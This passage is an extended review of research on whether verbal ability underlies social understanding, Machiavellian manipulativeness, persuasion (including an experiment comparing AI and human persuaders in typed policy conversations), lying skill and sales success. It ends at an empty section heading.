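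In *The link between basic visual processing and higher-level social cognition*, researchers used a version of the Eyes Test that shows a word's definition when the cursor rests on it. People don't have to consult a glossary, but they still have to judge which definition fits best.

Answer words are hard to remove from these tests. In *Response format changes the reading the mind in the eyes test performance*, Lim, Brewer and colleagues (2023) gave some people the usual four choices and had others type their own descriptions. Three raters compared the typed answers with dictionary and thesaurus entries. For "skeptical", they accepted "suspicious" and "leery" but not "confused". The average score was 7.3 out of 10 with the choices and 2.1 without them.

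When people typed their own answers, they didn't need to know the test's words, but they had to find precise words themselves. Verbal ability correlated with scores at .29, compared with .34 for the four-choice version. The .29 may well be too low, because most scores were near the bottom of the scale. Lim and colleagues cite a more encouraging earlier study of children aged 4 to 12, in which verbal ability was strongly related to scores only when the children had words to choose from.

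Pictures and rating scales avoid both problems. In O'Sullivan and Guilford's tests, people could answer by choosing a matching face. With the rating scales in Weis's Magdeburg test, people could report that a woman seemed very sad without knowing the word "despondent", though they still had to understand what she said in some of the recordings.

Video includes the voices and movements that a photograph leaves out. The Awareness of Social Inference Test, for example, has 18 short scenes, and people answer questions about them with "yes", "no" or "I don't know". They need to follow the dialogue but don't have to choose among rare words. Video doesn't reduce the role of verbal skill much if the answers still depend on language, as they did in the test from Murphy and Hall's review where people composed replies to filmed conversations.

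Researchers can also control for vocabulary statistically instead of changing the test. Lim and colleagues found that the four-choice Eyes Test correlated at .59 with a test based on videos of sarcasm, white lies and social blunders. The correlation fell only to .54 when they held verbal ability constant, which suggests that something else connects the two tests. However, about half the participants were autistic, and a mixed group can produce higher correlations than a more uniform one.

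In *Measuring Individual Differences in Measures of Autism Spectrum Disorders*, a study of 431 students, the Eyes Test correlated at .27 with general intelligence. It also correlated at .11 with how much students liked the humanities, and its contribution to predicting that liking was still .10 after controlling for intelligence and two questionnaires. Intelligence therefore explained little of the relationship, which was very weak to begin with.

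Controlling for vocabulary can remove some of the social skill that a test is meant to measure. Suppose a social test correlates at .40 with colleagues' ratings of how well someone handles conflict, and vocabulary correlates at .50 with the test and .30 with the ratings. Holding vocabulary constant lowers the correlation between the test and the ratings from .40 to .30. The lower figure would be fairer if vocabulary had only helped people understand the questions.

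But words for mental states may be part of social understanding. Poenitz and colleagues argue that people may need to know many such words to recognise complex states of mind. Someone who has learned the difference between disappointment and resentment may start to notice it in other people. Social understanding could also build vocabulary, because people who watch others closely have more use for words that describe them. In either case, holding vocabulary constant removes some real social skill from the scores along with the advantage in reading the questions. It also removes any general mental ability that contributes to both vocabulary and social skill.

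Controlling for vocabulary can also remove too little of its effect if the vocabulary test is unreliable, as the verbal test was in Osborne's example. Peterson and Miller suggest testing people on the particular words in the Eyes Test, which is close to what Hafner and colleagues did with familiarity. Such a test would show more precisely who lost points because they didn't know a word, but it still couldn't separate knowing the word "resentful" from understanding resentment.

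### Which way the words bias the result

Tests of social understanding that rely on words make social and verbal ability look more alike than they are. Suppose skill at reading eyes had nothing to do with vocabulary, but knowledge of the answer words accounted for 10% of the reliable variation in Eyes Test scores. The corrected correlation with vocabulary would be √.10 = .32, the same as the pooled estimate. Correcting for measurement error can't remove this bias. Someone who doesn't know "dispirited" today probably won't know it next week either, so the formula counts not knowing the word as a real difference in ability.

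A test that measures neither ability well can instead make the correlation look too low. Suppose the true correlation between social and verbal ability is .64, but only a quarter of the reliable variation in the test reflects social ability. The rest comes from peculiarities of the photographs unrelated to either ability. The corrected correlation would be √.25 × .64 = .32 again.

This is a realistic possibility because researchers have trouble establishing what the Eyes Test measures. In Olderbak and colleagues' larger sample, pairs of items correlated at only .08 on average. In *Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test Scores Demonstrate Poor Structural Properties*, Higgins, Savalei and colleagues (2025) analysed nine samples of 558 to 9,267 people. They tried two theoretical models, but neither fitted the scores in any sample, and they couldn't find a better one.

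Reliability also varies widely. *Sources of individual variability in a pragmatic reference game* cites a review in which estimates from 132 studies ranged from .17 to .96, with 57.9% below .70. A thesis based on 1,181 American adults, *An empirical evaluation of the reliability and validity*, concludes that researchers should not use the Eyes Test to measure social cognition until they have resolved such problems.

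The correlation of .32 between the Eyes Test and vocabulary therefore can't show whether the underlying abilities are unrelated or closely related. The likely direction of the error is clearer for some other tests. The George Washington test consists largely of written problems, so its high correlation with reading and writing probably overstates how closely the abilities are related. Murphy and Hall's much lower average correlation is less affected by this bias, because people saw or heard the strangers they were judging.

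## Questionnaires on Machiavellianism and manipulation

Tests of social understanding don't require anyone to get another person to do something. Research on manipulation starts with people who admit that they try to influence others by underhanded means. If these people were unusually intelligent, that would suggest that getting one's way with people depends on the same abilities as reasoning and using words. Researchers have found almost no relation between intelligence and manipulativeness, but they measured how willing people are to manipulate others, not how well they do it.

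### What the questionnaires measure

In 1970 the psychologists Richard Christie and Florence Geis published a personality questionnaire based on the ideas of Niccolò Machiavelli, whose sixteenth-century book *The Prince* advises rulers on seizing and keeping power. People rate how much they agree with statements, and a high score indicates Machiavellianism, a cynical view of people combined with a willingness to manipulate them.

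O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues (2012), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Dark Triad and Work Behavior*, sort the statements into three groups. Some express faith in manipulative tactics, such as hiding the real reason for an action unless it is useful to reveal it. Others express a cynical view of human nature, such as the claim that "all people have a vicious streak". The rest put expediency above principle, as in "It is hard to get ahead without cutting corners here and there".

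Agreeing with these statements takes no skill. Miriam could agree with all of them without knowing why Ruth objects to the new accounting system, and Daniel could win Ruth over even if he rejected them all.

In 2002 Paulhus and Williams grouped Machiavellianism with narcissism, which involves an inflated view of oneself, and psychopathy, which involves impulsiveness and a lack of remorse. They called the three traits the dark triad. Much of the evidence on Machiavellianism comes from reviews that cover all three.

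### Clever manipulators or struggling ones

*A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad-Intelligence Connection* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2013) sets out two opposed hypotheses. The "evil genius" hypothesis is that intelligent people are more likely to have exploitative personalities, because they may be better at limiting the damage that exploitation does to their relationships. The "compensatory" hypothesis is that people manipulate others because they lack the ability to succeed in more respectable ways, so manipulators should be less intelligent than average.

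O'Boyle and colleagues tested both hypotheses by pooling results from 48 independent samples with 10,313 participants. None of the three traits was significantly related to general mental ability, and the average correlations ranged from −.05 to .03. For Machiavellianism, the correlation was .079 among students and −.043 among other adults. The difference was statistically significant, but both correlations are too small to be of much use in judging a particular person.

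Michels (2021), in *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad*, carried out a larger meta-analysis of 143 studies, but most concerned psychopathy. Only 15 correlations, from 1,901 people, involved Machiavellianism. Their average was .024, with a 95% interval from −.022 to .069. Measurement error can't have weakened the correlation much. If the Machiavellianism questionnaires had a reliability of .75 and the intelligence tests .85, correcting for it would raise the top of the interval only to about .09.

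Michels also estimated the correlations with verbal and nonverbal intelligence separately. Verbal ability might help a manipulator in conversation, while abstract reasoning might help with planning a complicated scheme. He found no meaningful difference between the two correlations. People who are willing to manipulate others therefore don't seem to be especially good with words, although he had only 15 correlations to divide between kinds of intelligence.

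Some individual studies differ from the averages. *Evil geniuses?* (Dolan, 2018) reports on one with preliminary evidence that people high in Machiavellianism are better at reasoning about new problems. *Is IQ related to "dark triad" traits, like machiavellianism, narcissism, and sadism?* (Erceg, Greenberg and Cobeta, 2024) reports a correlation of −.02 between Machiavellianism and IQ in a later sample of 701 people, which fits the averages better.

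An average correlation near zero could hide a curved relation. O'Boyle and colleagues suggest that people with very low or very high scores on the dark traits might be less intelligent than those in between, since a moderate amount of manipulation could go with good judgement. Michels looked for a curve in the raw data on psychopathy and found nothing meaningful, but could not combine the studies of Machiavellianism in the same way because they were too few and too different.

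### Emotional intelligence and theory of mind

Machiavellianism is more clearly related to emotional intelligence. Miao, Humphrey and colleagues (2018), in *The relationship between emotional intelligence and the dark triad personality traits*, pooled 13 samples with 4,748 people and found a corrected correlation of −.29. The correlation was −.31 for ability tests and −.27 for self-ratings, a difference that was not statistically significant.

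Ability tests and self-ratings are only weakly related (Miao and colleagues cite corrected correlations of .12 to .23), so the agreement between the two figures is informative. If only self-ratings had shown the negative relation, the reason might have been that some people describe themselves unfavourably on every questionnaire. That explanation is less likely because the ability tests show the relation too.

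A correlation of −.31 leaves many exceptions. If both traits follow a bell curve, someone at the 90th percentile for Machiavellianism has about a one-in-three chance of being above the median for ability emotional intelligence.

The correlation also varies with the questionnaire. It was −.37 in studies that used Christie and Geis's scale and −.22 in those that used the Dirty Dozen, which covers all three dark traits in twelve statements. In a second meta-analysis, *Emotional intelligence and Machiavellianism* (Tsirimokou, Richardson and Palaskas, 2021), the average correlation across 17 papers was −.25. This adds only modest support, because the meta-analysis counted several samples twice and did not separate ability tests from self-ratings.

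Low verbal ability is unlikely to explain the negative correlation between Machiavellianism and scores on ability tests of emotional intelligence. In Bryan and Mayer's meta-analysis, emotional intelligence correlated at .35 with comprehension and knowledge. If Machiavellianism is unrelated to verbal knowledge, holding that knowledge constant would change Machiavellianism's correlation with emotional intelligence from −.31 to −.31 ÷ √(1 − .35²) = −.33. Among people with equal verbal ability, those more willing to manipulate others would still tend to do worse on emotional tests, which is some evidence that these tests measure something verbal tests do not.

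But scores on emotion management tests may partly reflect a person's values. Tsirimokou and colleagues describe a test in which people choose the action they would recommend to a character in a scenario. For example, the character's colleague might be upset about losing a promotion. A cynical test-taker might know what would comfort her but recommend that the character use her distress to take over her best client. If the scoring favours comforting her, the test-taker loses the point despite knowing how to do it.

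Miao and colleagues attribute the negative relation to empathy, which is a core part of emotional intelligence. Someone who feels another person's distress may be less willing to cause it. Causation could also run the other way, because people who see everyone else as selfish may pay less attention to what others feel.

The little evidence available doesn't suggest that manipulators do well on theory of mind tests, even though deceiving people requires some idea of what they believe. O'Boyle and colleagues' 2013 review cites a study by Paal and Bereczkei that found no link between Machiavellianism and theory of mind in adults, and one by Barlow, Qualter and Stylianou that found a small negative link in children. It also cites a narrative review by Jones and Paulhus, who concluded that Machiavellianism is unrelated to mind-reading.

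These results rule out less than they seem to. Theory of mind tests are often unreliable, so the studies could easily have missed a modest positive relation. Manipulating someone may also take only a little insight. For example, a person who guesses that a colleague wants a promotion can start hinting that he might get one.

### Whether high scorers get their way

The strongest evidence that people with high Machiavellianism scores are good at influencing others comes from bargaining experiments. James Shepperd, a psychologist at the University of Florida, wrote that high scorers use more kinds of manipulative behaviour than low scorers. He added that they tend to be more persuasive in bargaining and in mock courtrooms, citing Christie and Geis's own research and two studies from the 1980s.

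Bargaining results depend on more than persuasion, though. A person can get a good deal by making a low first offer, bluffing about other offers or feeling no guilt about leaving the other side with little. Suppose two people understand a seller equally well and speak equally well, but one of them is embarrassed to offer half the asking price. The other will probably pay less. An experimenter who wanted to credit that advantage to skill would have to show that it remained when both bargainers were equally willing to push for a good deal.

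The mock trials are harder to explain this way, because the person has to convince someone by what they say. But the results are for high scorers as a group, and don't show whether the more persuasive ones also had more verbal ability.

Wilson, Near and Miller (1996), in *Machiavellianism*, used psychological research to test evolutionary ideas about when manipulation benefits the manipulator. In a 2013 review, O'Boyle and colleagues cite them as observing that people often find Machiavellians charming and astute, at least at first. A good first impression could help in a single negotiation with a stranger, but may help less in dealing with the same people every week.

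Szijjártó and colleagues (2018), in *Machiavellianism and Reciprocity*, describe Machiavellianism as a form of free riding, in which a person benefits from others' cooperation without returning it. Free riders gain at first, but other group members may then withhold their contributions, and cooperation can collapse.

Economists have studied this kind of exploitation with the trust game, and some have also given players the Machiavellianism scale. In a typical version, one player sends money to another, the experimenter multiplies it, and the second player decides how much to return. A second player who keeps everything profits without having to persuade anyone, because the first player sends the money before the second makes any choice, and the two often never speak. Behaviour in the game therefore shows how willing a person is to exploit trust, but gives almost no information about how well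 they could win it.

Kashy and DePaulo, psychologists who studied everyday lying, cite Christie and Geis for the finding that people who score high on Machiavellianism don't exploit those who might retaliate. They also note that high scorers openly admit they will lie, though this admission doesn't show that they lie convincingly.

At work, people can usually retaliate. O'Boyle and colleagues' 2012 meta-analysis describes reasons to expect Machiavellians to do well there anyway. They may adapt to the people around them, build powerful networks and do conspicuous favours to look generous. But colleagues learn whom not to trust, and someone busy scheming has less time for the job. O'Boyle and colleagues expected the disadvantages to outweigh the advantages.

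Machiavellianism was associated with slightly worse job performance, as measured by objective results or by ratings from supervisors, colleagues and subordinates. The corrected correlation was −.07, which means that someone at the 90th percentile for Machiavellianism would have about a 54% chance of performing below the median, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. The correlation also varied between settings. O'Boyle and colleagues estimated that in 80% of settings the true correlation falls within a range that includes zero, so Machiavellians may do slightly better than average in some jobs.

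Machiavellianism correlated at .25 with counterproductive behaviour such as theft and mistreating colleagues, and the relation was positive in more than 90% of settings. The questionnaires therefore capture something about how people behave, though they predict misconduct much better than success.

But job performance is a poor measure of persuasion. Of the 146 samples with data on performance or misconduct for any of the three dark traits, 60 came from law enforcement and only 11 from sales or marketing. A police officer's rating may depend on accurate reports and good judgement as much as on persuading people. O'Boyle and colleagues also left out laboratory experiments, so their result doesn't contradict the findings on bargaining. High scorers may be good at getting what they want from a stranger in an hour and still perform slightly worse than others over several years in a job.

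### Willingness and skill

These findings make it doubtful that high scorers are master manipulators. Michels warns, as O'Boyle and colleagues did in 2012, that wanting to manipulate people is different from being able to. Michels also sees no convincing evidence that Machiavellians get ahead, so he thinks it makes little sense to ask how they succeed without superior intelligence.

A zero correlation between willingness to manipulate and intelligence is compatible with almost any relation between manipulative skill and intelligence. For example, if manipulative skill depended entirely on verbal ability, but articulate people were no more or less willing to manipulate than anyone else, Machiavellianism scores would not correlate with verbal ability.

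The questionnaires would be only slightly better evidence about skill if high scorers were in fact more skilful. If scores correlate at *a* with actual skill and at zero with verbal ability, the correlation between skill and verbal ability can lie anywhere between −√(1 − *a*²) and √(1 − *a*²). If *a* is .50, which is generous for a questionnaire about attitudes, the range is −.87 to .87.

The questionnaire would have to correlate with manipulative skill at about .92 for its zero correlation with verbal ability to show, on its own, that this skill is no more closely related to verbal ability than social intelligence is (.38). With a correlation that high, the questionnaire would practically be a test of the skill itself.

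The questionnaires also rely on manipulators to admit to manipulating. Someone who believes in hiding their motives has a reason to deny it, especially if an employer will see the answers. If more intelligent people are better at spotting which answers look bad, some of the most intelligent manipulators will get low scores, and the correlation between intelligence and willingness to manipulate will look lower than it is. O'Boyle and colleagues' 2013 review recommends having other people rate the person instead. That would reduce the problem, though a manipulator whose colleagues never notice the manipulation would still get a low rating.

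Willingness to manipulate may also matter mainly in combination with ability. An articulate person who enjoys manipulating others might be very good at it, while an equally willing person with less verbal ability might be caught at once. Averaging their results would make Machiavellianism seem not to help. Michels notes that researchers have yet to explore whether intelligence changes the effect of the dark traits on outcomes. To find out, they would need to measure willingness and verbal ability in the same people and count how often each person succeeded.

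## Experiments that measure persuasion itself

To find out how often people persuade others, researchers have to watch them try. Test scores are a poor substitute, because a person can read faces, know how people usually react to bad news and still say something that puts the listener off. Researchers instead record what an audience thinks, let someone argue with them and then ask again. A control group that talks about something else shows how far opinions would have moved anyway. The difference between the groups reflects whatever the persuader did well, whether that was choosing words, guessing at motives or staying patient.

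Few researchers have measured social ability this way. According to *Quantifying social performance*, they have relied mostly on questionnaires and on tests that involve no interaction, and there are hardly any modern performance tests of social intelligence. Persuasion is hard to measure partly because every attempt takes another person's time, and that person's reaction depends on many things besides the persuader. A fair comparison also needs many persuaders to argue about the same issues with similar audiences.

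### Typed conversations about policy

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) met these conditions on a large scale, collecting 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. They mainly wanted to find out whether AI systems could out-persuade skilled people, but in doing so they measured several groups of human persuaders.

In the main experiments, each of these people rated a position on one of ten UK policy issues using three scales from 0 to 100. They then exchanged typed messages with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes and rated the position again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a human or an AI. The control group instead chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

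In a three-week tournament with four rounds, 1,154 members of an online survey panel held 9,475 conversations, and those who seemed most persuasive advanced to the next round. Hackenburg and colleagues invited roughly the top tenth to join the main study as persuaders, and 87 took part. They also recruited ordinary panel members, professional canvassers from a UK fundraising firm, and debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition.

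| Persuaders | Number | Pay | Preparation | Shift in attitude, compared with control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | £12 an hour, £10 prize for the top tenth | None | 4.7 points |
| Tournament winners | 87 | £24 an hour, prizes up to £1,000, bonus for each conversation | 4 days' notice, 3 hours' practice | 7.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 an hour, prizes up to £1,000 | 7 days' notice | 6.9 points |
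| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 an hour, prizes up to £1,000, bonus for each conversation | 21 days' notice, 8 hours' paid research, 1.5 hours' practice | 8.3 points |

The AI systems shifted attitudes by about 13 points, more than any human group did. They beat the debaters by 4.6 points, the tournament winners by 5.6 and the canvassers by 5.9.

Among the humans, the debaters did best, with a lead of 3.6 points over random laypeople. They had competed for nearly nine years on average and four were world champions, so they were probably far above average in verbal ability, although a debating record doesn't measure that directly. They also had better pay, three weeks' notice and a day's paid research, and they had chosen the positions that all the human groups argued for. Because selection, pay and practice all differed at once, the experiment can't show how much each of them, or verbal ability,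 contributed to the lead.

The debaters are more comparable to the tournament winners, since both groups could win the same prizes and earned similar bonuses. The debaters led by only 1.1 points, and the 95% intervals overlap widely (6.8 to 9.7 for the debaters and 5.8 to 8.7 for the winners). Years of training in argument and more research time therefore gave the debaters at most a modest advantage over people picked for their results. The winners may also have had large vocabularies, so this is only weak evidence that verbal ability matters little.

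The canvassers had the most experience, with a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers, but they did slightly worse than the tournament winners. *Quantifying social performance* suggests treating social performance as expertise that people build through practice in a particular kind of situation. That would fit the canvassers' result, because they had learned to persuade people face to face, and much of what they had learned may not have helped them when typing. However, there were only 19 canvassers, and they had no practice on the platform.

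### Why some groups did better

Hackenburg and colleagues think the amount of information a persuader supplies explains much of the difference. They counted the checkable factual claims in each conversation and compared each condition's average count with its average effect on attitudes. On a logarithmic scale, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in effect between conditions.

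The 89% applies to averages for whole groups, so counting claims might predict the outcome of a single conversation much less well. The figure was also .89 among the human groups alone, but that calculation included only four groups, and a straight line often fits four points well. Groups that made more claims also differed in other ways, such as how long they had prepared.

Two further tests are more informative. In the first, 43 of the debaters returned for eight hours of coaching. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's attitude, and look up what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more checkable claims. Their effect on attitudes rose by only 1.0 point, which was not statistically significant (95% interval −0.5 to 2.5).

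The coaching result is compatible with the idea that facts persuade. The debaters started from a low base: the percentages imply that they went from about three checkable claims per conversation to about four and a half, while the AI made about 37. If each proportional increase in claims had helped the debaters as much as it seemed to help the AI, 54% more claims would have gained them about 1.6 points, which is well inside the interval. The result also leaves open whether more coaching would have helped.

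In the second test, Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed. The debaters' replies had averaged 54 words and taken about 95 seconds to write, whereas the AI had produced 294 words in less than a second. With these limits, the AI did no better than the coached debaters. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

The slowed AI still made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, more than twice as many as the coached debaters it tied with. If only the number of claims mattered, the AI should have been more persuasive. The debaters may have chosen better claims or fitted them better to the person they were talking to, which would be a skill that a count of claims doesn't measure. The estimate is too imprecise to show how large that skill is.

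The debaters typed 54 words in 95 seconds, or about 34 words a minute, and most people talk several times faster than that. Persuaders also couldn't paste in text or type while they waited for a reply. Someone who can quickly recall relevant facts and put them into clear sentences might therefore gain more from that ability in speech, where typing wouldn't slow them down.

### Donations and lasting effects

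People can change their rating of a policy without giving anything up, so Hackenburg and colleagues ran another experiment, this time with money. They recruited 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. After a typed conversation with a canvasser or an AI, people could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence and the AI raised them by 21.3 pence.

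The AI had instructions to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves, but people rated it above the canvassers on all seven mechanisms that Hackenburg and colleagues asked about, including emotional appeal. Those ratings are weak evidence of what the AI did, since people who have just been persuaded to donate may rate every part of the conversation highly.

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9. After about four and a half months, the researchers detected no effect on a new donation decision. The differences between groups of human persuaders therefore reflect only how far they moved people on the day, and would not capture the effect of a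 persuader whose listeners thought the matter over and changed their minds a month later.

### How much individuals differ

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated how much debaters differ from one another, and how much laypeople do. Pooling the groups, they found that the standard deviation of persuaders' true effects within a group was about 0.7 points. The highest individual estimate, for one of the coached debaters, was 9.9 points, 4.0 points below the AI's average in the same experiments.

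A spread of 0.7 points is small compared with the 3.6-point gap between random laypeople and debaters. If the same spread applies to laypeople, someone at the 90th percentile for persuasive skill would shift attitudes by about 5.6 points and someone at the 10th percentile by about 3.8. The better persuader would have nearly 50% more effect per conversation, though nobody could notice the difference by watching the two at work.

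The estimate of 0.7 may be too low. Hackenburg and colleagues calculated the chance that a new persuader from each group would beat the AI. Their figure for tournament winners, 0.09%, implies a spread of about 2 points within that group. For the debaters, their statistical model estimated a spread of exactly zero, which usually means that the data were too noisy to reveal one, so they used the pooled figure instead.

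The tournament gives another reason for doubt. Its winners outperformed random laypeople by 2.5 points. If laypeople's true effects have a spread of 0.7 points, a tournament that perfectly identified the best tenth would select people only 1.2 points above average. A real tournament would select some of the wrong people, so its winners' lead would be much smaller. Either laypeople differ by more than 0.7 points, or most of the winners' lead came from better pay, advance notice and practice.

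### Why a persuader's score is so unreliable

The tournament would have made many mistakes because one conversation is weak evidence about the person who conducted it. Some listeners are about to change their minds anyway, some are tired, and some click a slightly different place on the scale the second time. I assume that these influences give the result of a single conversation a standard deviation of 15 points. The widths of the study's intervals suggest that the real figure is about 15 to 18.

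Averaging over several conversations reduces the noise. With eight conversations each, roughly what the random laypeople had, it falls to 15 ÷ √8 = 5.3 points. That is still more than seven times the true spread. That makes a persuader's average score very unreliable:

reliability = 0.7² ÷ (0.7² + 15² ÷ 8) = 0.49 ÷ 28.6 = .017

Less than 2% of the variation in the scores would come from skill, so ranking the persuaders by score would be almost random. Even if the true spread were 2 points, the reliability would be only about .12. By comparison, the tests of social intelligence that Bryan and Mayer pooled had an average reliability of .63, which seemed poor.

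A persuader would need about 1,070 conversations to reach a reliability of .70. At 14 minutes each, that is 250 hours of typing. If the true spread were 2 points, about 130 conversations, or 30 hours, would be enough. The group averages don't have this problem because each one comes from about a thousand conversations, which leaves only about half a point of noise.

The same calculation shows why it is hard to find out whether verbal ability makes people persuasive. Suppose the true correlation between the two is .50, and a researcher gives the random laypeople a vocabulary test with a reliability of .90. She could expect to observe a correlation of .50 × √(.017 × .90) = .06. With 132 people, the margin of error is about ±.17, so she would most likely conclude that the two were unrelated.

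Spearman's correction would not solve her problem. She would have to divide the observed correlation by .12, which would increase the margin of error from .17 to about 1.4, more than the difference between no correlation and a perfect one. To have a good chance of detecting the correlation, she would need about 2,000 persuaders with eight conversations each, or 16,000 conversations in total. That is nearly as many as Hackenburg and colleagues collected in all their experiments.

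This noise also affects the estimated spread of 0.7 points. On the same assumption of 15 points, a rough calculation suggests that the data are compatible with a true spread anywhere from zero to about 1.7 points. The estimate therefore doesn't show that people hardly differ in persuasive skill. It is safer to conclude that differences of 4 or 5 points between people in the same group must be rare, at least in typed conversations about policy.

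### What typed conversations between strangers leave out

Typing removes much of what helped Daniel win Ruth over. At a keyboard, he couldn't have noticed her go quiet or used a gentle tone of voice.

He could also offer her a role that removed her fear for her job, whereas persuaders in Hackenburg and colleagues' study could only give people reasons to think differently. Many of the people they talked to probably had no private stake in the policy, so being good at guessing hidden fears would not have helped persuade them. The experiment is therefore closer to a test of writing a good leaflet than of targeted persuasion, although the persuaders could reply to what each person said.

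The experiments also left out existing relationships between persuader and audience. *Quantifying social performance* cites research suggesting that people typically get better at dealing with someone as they get to know them. Ruth and Daniel were colleagues, and she had some idea of whether he kept his promises. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that persuaders the audience already knows and trusts might do better than strangers, and that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than the groups recruited for the study.

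The people being persuaded were also unusual, since they had signed up for paid surveys and agreed to discuss an issue with a stranger. For many persuaders, a large part of the work is getting a reluctant person to listen at all, and the experimenters had already done that part.

Individuals therefore plausibly differ more in persuasiveness in ordinary life than they did in the study. But voice and face may add less than people expect. Hackenburg and colleagues cite one experiment in which political videos were only slightly more persuasive than the same content in text, and another in which attentive, nonjudgmental listening did not make video conversations more persuasive. But they also cite field experiments in which longer conversations with canvassers durably changed people's political attitudes. Showing that some people have a persuasive skill that doesn't come through in text would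 require comparing the same persuaders in text and in person, and none of these experiments does that.

### Convincing people of things that aren't true

The people in Hackenburg and colleagues' study were poor judges of whether the claims they read were accurate. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (.05) with whether people felt the persuader had made things up. False claims went with about as much attitude change as true ones, so sounding right was apparently enough to persuade people. Some psychologists have studied the ability to sound right on its own, and have also given the speakers or writers intelligence tests.

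*Bullshit Ability as an Honest Signal of Intelligence* (Turpin, Kara-Yakoubian and colleagues, 2021) reports two studies with 1,017 participants. The Oikofuge's blog post *More About Bullshit* describes the method. Students said how well they knew ten concepts, four of which, such as "Neural Acceptance", did not exist. The researchers treated claims to know the invented concepts as willingness to bluff. Some of the students then tried to write a convincing explanation of each concept, making one up where necessary, and other students rated how accurate and satisfying the made-up explanations seemed.

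The better bluffers scored higher on both a short vocabulary test and a nonverbal reasoning test. Students who were more willing to bluff scored lower on both, and willingness did not correlate with skill. The questionnaires on Machiavellianism could not show this difference between willingness and skill, and a researcher who measured only willingness would have drawn the wrong conclusion about how skill relates to intelligence.

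The study also measures both vocabulary and how convincing the same person is, which is a rare combination. But the task favours people who are good with words. A rater who knows nothing about "Neural Acceptance" can judge an explanation only by how well it reads, and has no opinion to give up. Miriam would probably do well at it, but that wouldn't show that she could persuade Ruth, who has reasons to resist and knows the accounting system better than Miriam does.

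Experiments on lying test persuasion against a more suspicious audience. Typically, people argue for their real opinion on one occasion and for the opposite on another, and judges guess which is which. The judges are right about 54% of the time, slightly better than chance. Bond and DePaulo reviewed this research in 2008 and concluded that the outcome depends more on who is lying than on who is judging. That would mean people differ a good deal in their skill at lying.

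The conclusion has the same weakness as a persuader's score from a few conversations. If each person tells one lie, a researcher can't distinguish a good liar from an ordinary person who happened to tell a good lie. *Is It the Judge, the Sender, or Just the Individual Message?* analyses more than 45,000 judgements in which each sender had supplied several messages, so the sender's effect could be separated from the message's. The analysis did not support the claim that the accuracy of a judgement depends on the sender. People might still differ in how believable they seem in general. When someone seems honest, judges make more mistakes about that person's lies and fewer about their truths, so overall accuracy stays the same.

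In *Deceptively simple*, Wright, Berry and Bird (2013) review their 2012 experiment, in which people lied to one another in person. Fifty-one adults sat in circles of five or six and took turns speaking for about 20 seconds, giving either their true opinion or a false one. The others marked each statement as a truth or a lie. The most credible speaker and the most accurate judge won £50 prizes. Each person spoke 10 or 20 times, which makes the scores more reliable than usual.

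Better liars were also better at spotting lies, and neither skill seemed related to IQ or to emotional intelligence. This could reflect a social ability that intelligence tests miss, since lying well and catching liars both require some idea of what the other person is thinking. Not every experiment of this kind has found the link between the two skills. The evidence on IQ is thin, because only 31 of the participants took the intelligence test, and a true correlation of .35 could easily go unnoticed in a group that small. The emotional measures were self-report questionnaires. *Good Liars Are Neither ‘Dark’ Nor Self-Deceptive*, a later experiment that used the same game with 75 adults, found that better liars did not score higher on Machiavellianism or the other dark traits.

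*Are Intelligent People Better Liars?* (Sarzyńska-Wawer, Hanusz and colleagues, 2023) tested a much larger group of 400 Polish adults, who argued both for and against their real views on subjects such as compulsory vaccination and whether Robert Lewandowski is the best Polish footballer. Each person spoke about one subject without preparation and typed statements about another. Three readers then judged whether each statement was sincere, using transcripts of the spoken ones.

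In a study by Sarzyńska-Wawer and colleagues, people who did better on a nonverbal reasoning test told more believable spoken lies, but the test explained only about 3% of the variation (a correlation of roughly .17). Verbal fluency, measured by how many animals and how many words beginning with "p" a person could name in a minute, did not improve the prediction. For written lies, no test significantly predicted believability. The estimated effects of reasoning on spoken and written lies were too close, given their margins of error, to show that they differed. Sarzyńska-Wawer and colleagues may still be right in suggesting that people who have time to plan and edit don't need to be as quick-witted.

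Sarzyńska-Wawer and colleagues describe an earlier study of 55 people that found no relation between intelligence and lying skill. Another study found that more intelligent people were better at faking a personality questionnaire to suit an employer. Faking a questionnaire only requires a good guess at which answers the employer wants, with no performance in front of an audience.

Skill with words may still help people sound sincere, despite the result for fluency. Naming animals quickly is only one part of verbal ability, and Turpin and colleagues found a relation with vocabulary. The lying scores were also crude, since each person told only one spoken lie and one written lie, each scored from 0 to 3. Such noisy scores would hide a moderate relation as easily here as in the typed conversations about policy.

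The statements that readers believed, true and false together, were almost 60% longer than those they didn't, which suggests that words did matter. Hackenburg and colleagues' most persuasive groups also supplied the most material. Length could persuade by itself, or people with more to say on a subject could both write more and argue better. Neither explanation requires the speaker to know anything about the particular listener.

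## What predicts success in selling

Salespeople persuade for a living, and their employers record the results. Selling is closer to everyday persuasion than typed conversations with strangers about policy are, because customers spend real money and often meet the same salesperson several times. Salespeople also have more conversations. A persuader in the policy experiments would have needed about 1,070 to get a reasonably reliable score, and a salesperson who talks to five customers a day has that many within a year.

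However, sales figures also depend on the product, the price, the territory and how many people the salesperson approaches. Suppose Miriam and Daniel both sell accounting software. Miriam's territory has three hundred growing companies, while Daniel's has forty, most of which bought a new system last year. Miriam could persuade a smaller share of her customers than Daniel does and still sell more. If their territories were equal but Daniel made twice as many calls, he might sell more just by being persistent.

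Researchers can partly adjust for differences between territories by subtracting each salesperson's target from their sales. But a target is only a manager's estimate of what the territory should produce, and it doesn't show how much of the result came from effort.

### Managers' ratings and sales figures

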